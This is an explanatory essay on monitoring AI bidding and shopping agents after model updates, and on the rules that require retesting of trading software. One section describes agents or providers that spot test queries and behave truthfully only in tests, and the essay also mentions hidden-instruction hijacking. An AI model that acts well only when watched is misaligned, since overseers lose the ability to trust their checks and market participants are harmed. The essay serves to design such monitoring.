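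None of these methods shows whether an agent's bids have changed. First-token probabilities can shift because a provider has moved the same model to different hardware. When Wang and colleagues added hidden system prompts to unchanged models, their tool-choice method wrongly reported a different model in 1 of 15 tests, while comparing whole responses did so in 10 of 15. This makes their method fairer to an honest provider, but a prompt edit can ruin an agent's bidding without changing its choice of tools.

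Identity checks are most useful when an agent reaches its model through a reseller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints of unofficial resellers, and 11 failed. They caution that different behaviour doesn't prove a different model, and that a service that passes today may switch models later. Cheap identity checks therefore can't replace planted auctions and are best used to decide when to run them.

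### Responding to an alarm

After an alarm, the operator can compare agents on the new version with similar agents on the old one, much as Goke and colleagues compared publishers. Suppose both groups bid 60 on average before an update, and afterwards the updated group bids 51 and the other 57. The fall of 3 in the unchanged group probably reflects demand, which leaves 6 of the updated group's fall of 9 to attribute to the update. But in a first-price auction, the unchanged agents may have lowered their bids because their updated rivals did, in which case the comparison underestimates the update's effect.

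Testing a version before it trades is safer. An operator could run 100 planted auctions and admit the version if it misreports in no more than nine. A version that is truthful 95% of the time would fail about 3% of the time, and one that is truthful 85% of the time would pass about 6% of the time. The auctions can run in parallel, so the test need not delay a release by more than a few hours.

Some problems appear only in a real market, so an operator has reason to admit a new version in stages. The operator would learn more by switching a few whole markets to it, such as all sales of office chairs, than by switching a few agents in each market. Similar markets would stay on the old version for comparison, which is possible only if the provider keeps that version available. German petrol stations' margins rose only where all the competitors had adopted the software, so a trial with one station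 per town would have missed the increase. In a second-price auction, by contrast, a mixture of versions can do more harm than a complete switch.

Temporary limits on the size of trades reduce the damage while the operator gathers evidence. Suppose a bad trade can lose at most $50, and each agent takes part in one planted auction for every live trade. If the operator pools the results from 100 agents, it detects the fall in truthfulness after about 130 live trades in total, so losses can't exceed about $6,500. If it tests each agent separately, it needs about 130 live trades per agent, or 13,000 in total, and losses could reach about $650,000. But limits also keep good new agents from competing, so the operator should say in advance which test it will use to decide when to lift them.

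The operator can also prepare fallback rules that depend less on how agents behave. It might replace an estimated reserve price with a low fixed one, or hold all offers until a deadline and deliver them in random order. Changing a setting is safer than changing the auction format, because bidders in advertising auctions needed weeks or months to adapt to a new format. The operator should test the fallback on current models. A clock auction would have been a poor fallback for GPT-5 Mini, which never completed one. Nobody seems to have published a field test of trading limits or fallback rules for AI agents, so this advice rests on theory and evidence from other markets.

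### False alarms and recognisable tests

An operator with 100 observations a day and one false alarm per 10,000 observations gets between three and four false alarms a year. If one harmful update arrives each year, nearly four in five alarms are false, and staff may start to ignore them. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises the threshold by 2.3, which delays detection by about 33 observations. This delay is only a third of a day for the pooled agents, but a month for an agent tested alone.

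Agents or their deployers may also learn to recognise the tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* warns that a provider could spot monitoring queries and answer only those consistently, and its own one-letter prompt would be easy to spot. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choice of tools. The small model passed on the 48 kinds of task it had trained on but failed on 12 new ones, so the researchers recommend private tests that change regularly. Keeping tests private makes it harder for deployers to challenge a result, but the operator can publish each set once it is no longer in use.

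Planted auctions are easier to disguise than one-letter prompts because they can use ordinary listings. But OpenAI's newest model shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested, and a version that bids truthfully only in tests would pass every check on planted bids. The operator can look for this by comparing the live bids of updated and unchanged agents for similar items. If the updated agents start bidding less but their planted bids stay truthful, they may be detecting the tests. Their owners may instead value the items less, so the operator should repeat the planted auctions in a new form before drawing a conclusion.

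## Existing rules: retesting and disclosure when a trading program or AI system changes

Marketplace operators that test a new model version before letting it trade do so voluntarily. In financial markets, the law already requires many firms to test a trading program before updating it. One broker's failure in August 2012 shows the risk of updating software without proper checks.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

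Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. In July 2012 it updated its order router, a program that splits each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends them to exchanges. The update let customers use a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that was due to start on 1 August. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what went wrong.

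The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a parent order was filled, and never retested the function. In 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. On 1 August the flag started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. With no working counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled.

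The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and about $3.15 billion in unwanted short sales, and lost over $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight did more than half of the trading, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

The exchange's new programme prompted the update but didn't cause the loss. The seven updated servers handled the same kind of order correctly that morning, under the same market rules.

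Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but this revealed nothing because the programme that used the flag hadn't started yet. A staged release of an AI agent has the same weakness if the early stages don't include the situations in which the new version behaves differently.

Knight made the problem worse when it tried to fix it. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and the flag then started Power Peg on those as well. Going back to an old version is safe only if everything it interacts with still suits that version. For an AI agent, that includes its prompt, its tools and perhaps its rivals.

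The SEC found that Knight lacked simple controls. Nobody had to check the technician's work, and no program compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't set these emails up as alerts and nobody acted on them.

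### What trading firms must do before an update

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to block duplicate orders, orders with an abnormal price or size, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit. Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule covers orders that customers send through the broker's connection, so it applies regardless of who wrote the customer's software.

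The rule contains little about software updates specifically. The SEC treated Knight's lack of deployment procedures as a breach of the general duty to manage risk. The chief executive bases the certificate on periodic tests of the controls, according to *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body. FINRA also requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register.

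EU law is more explicit. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which the UK kept a copy of when it left the EU, an investment firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market before deploying or substantially updating it. A person chosen by senior management must also authorise the release. For every material change, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

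The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's prices, order sizes, positions and number of trading venues. If a strategy is repeated more than a preset number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee restarts it. This control would probably have stopped Power Peg early. The firm must have a kill function that cancels all its unexecuted orders at once, and the firm must be able to identify which algorithm sent each order.

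Identifying the algorithm doesn't necessarily identify its version. A separate regulation on transaction reports, 2017/590, requires an identification code unique to each set of software or each trading strategy, so a firm that updates the software but keeps the strategy may be able to keep the same identification code.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also places duties on the venues. Before a substantial update, members must use the venue's test facility to show that the algorithm can connect, place and cancel orders, and recover from a lost data feed. They must also certify that they have tested it against disorderly trading, and explain how. The venue doesn't have to check the quality of those tests, but it must be able to suspend a member and cancel its orders, and its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds.

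### When a model update counts as a material change

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) clarified what triggers retesting in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). The briefing defines a material change as one that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm or strategy. Its examples include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside supplier. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The briefing isn't binding, but national supervisors are likely to use it.

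A new language model behind a trading agent would easily meet this definition, and an edited prompt could too. The firm remains fully responsible even if another company supplies the algorithm, and it must be able to suspend trading without that company's consent. A firm can't approve, date or test a change it doesn't know about, so to comply it would have to run the model itself or find a provider that promises a fixed version and notice of any change.

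Recent proposals would leave these duties largely unchanged. In April 2025, ESMA's *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers* (2025) proposed replacing the regulation on venues, mainly to add rules on automatic trading halts and to fit the EU's newer law on digital resilience in finance. The 2017 text was still in force in September 2026. In the United States, Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes a June 2026 plan to abolish Rule 611, which restricts trading at prices worse than another exchange's best quote. The plan would amend rule 15c3-5 only to reflect that change.

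### How well the trading rules work

No study seems to compare similar firms with and without these rules, so the evidence comes from accidents and inspections. Knight's accident happened more than eight months after rule 15c3-5 took full effect. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, largely by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked. They didn't ask what would happen if the router itself went wrong.

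A later accident happened in May 2022, when a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let the remaining $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and European share prices briefly fell. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it.

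After that crash, ESMA and national supervisors reviewed firms' order controls in 2024. Most firms had them, but practices were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA now expects every firm to have hard blocks, which a trader can't override. It also says firms must apply size limits to parent orders as well as child orders. Limits on parent orders matter because an algorithm can do great damage through child orders of ordinary size, as Power Peg did.

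These controls are a good model for spending limits on AI agents because they don't depend on how an agent reasons. But they catch only obvious errors. No sensible price limit would have blocked the bid of 63 that sent the item to the wrong buyer in the first auction example, and sellers that match each other's prices would pass every order-size check.

Incentives also differ. Knight paid the SEC $12 million to settle the case, under 3% of what the accident itself had cost, so it already had a strong financial reason to avoid such errors. By contrast, a seller profits if its updated agent begins to charge collusive prices, which makes its self-certification much less convincing.

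### Rules for AI systems

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. A modification is substantial if it is made after the system goes on the market, the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. A customer who makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties.

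Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. That duty comes closer than most to addressing the problem of many agents in one market, but it will be some time before anybody can judge its effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

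The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary shopping or bidding agents. According to ESMA, it doesn't include AI-based trading either, although the EU reviews the list every year. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, and so would an AI system that assigns pupils to schools. But a conventional matching algorithm may not count as AI under the Act, and an agent that only helps a parent rank schools is a different system from the one that assigns places.

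The Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, including the large language models behind most agents. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date for firms that build on their models. The documentation helps a deployer find out what it is running, but the provider doesn't have to test how a new version bids. A deployer that fine-tunes a model rarely takes on these duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

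Since a change in the law in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for future updates to medical software, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the device itself. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. It can then release any update that stays within the plan and passes the tests, without a new application.

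A marketplace could adopt the same idea by approving a test instead of a version. Its plan might allow operators to move to a newer model from the same provider if the agent passes a set of planted auctions and keeps to its old spending limit for a week. A new payment method or the power to negotiate with other agents would fall outside the plan and need a full review.

The FDA's approach works best when the manufacturer controls the updates. A plan has to describe specific changes, so a manufacturer can't just write that its supplier will improve the model. A marketplace therefore couldn't copy the whole scheme for agents built on models that change without notice, but it could still require the test at regular intervals.

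### What covers a shopping agent today

If an agent trades shares through an EU investment firm, the firm has to retest it after a material change, but none of the rules described so far requires a retest when the provider updates the model behind an agent that buys shoes or advertising space.

Consumer law covers a small part of the gap. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services applies when a business supplies a consumer with a digital service, which should include most personal shopping agents. A supplier that changes the service more than is needed to keep it in line with the contract must have a valid reason set out in the contract and inform the consumer. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the consumer can usually cancel within 30 days, unless the supplier lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost.

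The right to keep the old version would help an owner whose agent has started to bargain badly. But the owner has to notice first, and Project Deal suggests that many wouldn't. The directive also gives no rights to the other people in the market, who may lose more from an update than the agent's owner does.

### Identifiers that leave out the model

Any duty to retest after an update depends on someone knowing about the update. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier that people dealing with it could use to look up information about the system. An aircraft's registration can similarly be used to look up information about that aircraft and others of the same type. The proposed framework can include the model version, but it is not a technical standard.

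Working standards focus on who an agent is and what it may spend. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google launched in 2025, lets agents describe themselves in a file called an Agent Card, which the operator can sign cryptographically. Google and its partners published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol a month later. In January 2026 Google and several retailers added the Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers shopping from product search to checkout and can use AP2 for payment. The table describes the payment and commerce standards as first published.

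| Scheme | What it establishes | Does it record the model version? |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and co-authors' identifiers | Which instance is acting and what kind of system it is | It can |
| Signed A2A Agent Card | Who issued the description of the agent | Not as a required field; the card's version number is the agent's own |
| AP2 | What the user authorised the agent to buy | No |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | That a request comes from an agent Visa recognises | No |
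| Universal Commerce Protocol | Which shopping functions each side supports | No; its version number is the protocol's |

The version number on an Agent Card could easily mislead a marketplace. The operator chooses the number, and might raise it after redesigning a menu but not after switching models. Even an honest operator may not know that the provider has changed the model. A signature proves who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but the agent itself may have changed after the card was signed.

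The record would be more reliable if the model provider attached a signed version label to every response and the operator passed it on to the marketplace. That label wouldn't reveal an edited prompt, so the operator would also have to label its own software and change that label after every edit. The marketplace could then keep separate baselines and ratings for each combination of the two labels, and check suspicious labels with the identity tests described earlier.

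The AP2 payment standard also lets a user sign an instruction such as "buy these shoes for less than $100", and the limit still applies after the model changes. But an update that made the agent pay $95 instead of $70 would comply with the instruction.

### Objections to compulsory retesting

Cost is the most obvious objection. A provider may update a model every couple of months, and an agent sold on twenty marketplaces might then need twenty tests each time, with much of the work duplicated. Marketplaces with the same auction format could share the results of a basic test, but each would still need to add a few tests of its own because operators use different prompts.

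Providers may also want to keep their release schedules and methods secret. They could give the marketplace a random label that changes with each update, so that it knows when to retest without learning what has changed. Trading partners should not receive the label, because a dishonest seller that knows which version it faces can look up wording that fools that version, or practise on a copy.

Delaying safety fixes is a more serious problem. If a provider finds that sellers can hijack its agents with hidden instructions, waiting a week for bidding tests could cost users more than slightly worse bidding would. An emergency route could let the provider install the fix at once, while the marketplace lowers the agents' spending limits until they pass the usual tests. The lower limits would also discourage providers from calling every release a safety fix. Providers would still need to check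 the fix itself before installing it, since Knight's worst decision after the market opened was a hurried repair.

The last objection is that testing favours large firms. A $5,000 test costs an operator half a cent per trade if it makes a million trades between updates, but $5 per trade if it makes a thousand. EU rules reduce this burden by requiring venues to provide test facilities, and ESMA accepts that firms with simple algorithms can test less than firms with complex ones. A marketplace could go further and exempt small operators.

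However, an exemption based on the operator's size would miss a risk particular to AI agents. Five hundred small operators that use the same model can change a market as much as one large firm, because a model update can change all their agents on the same day. The threshold should instead depend on the model's share of the market. There should be one shared test for the model and a short, cheap test for each operator's prompt.
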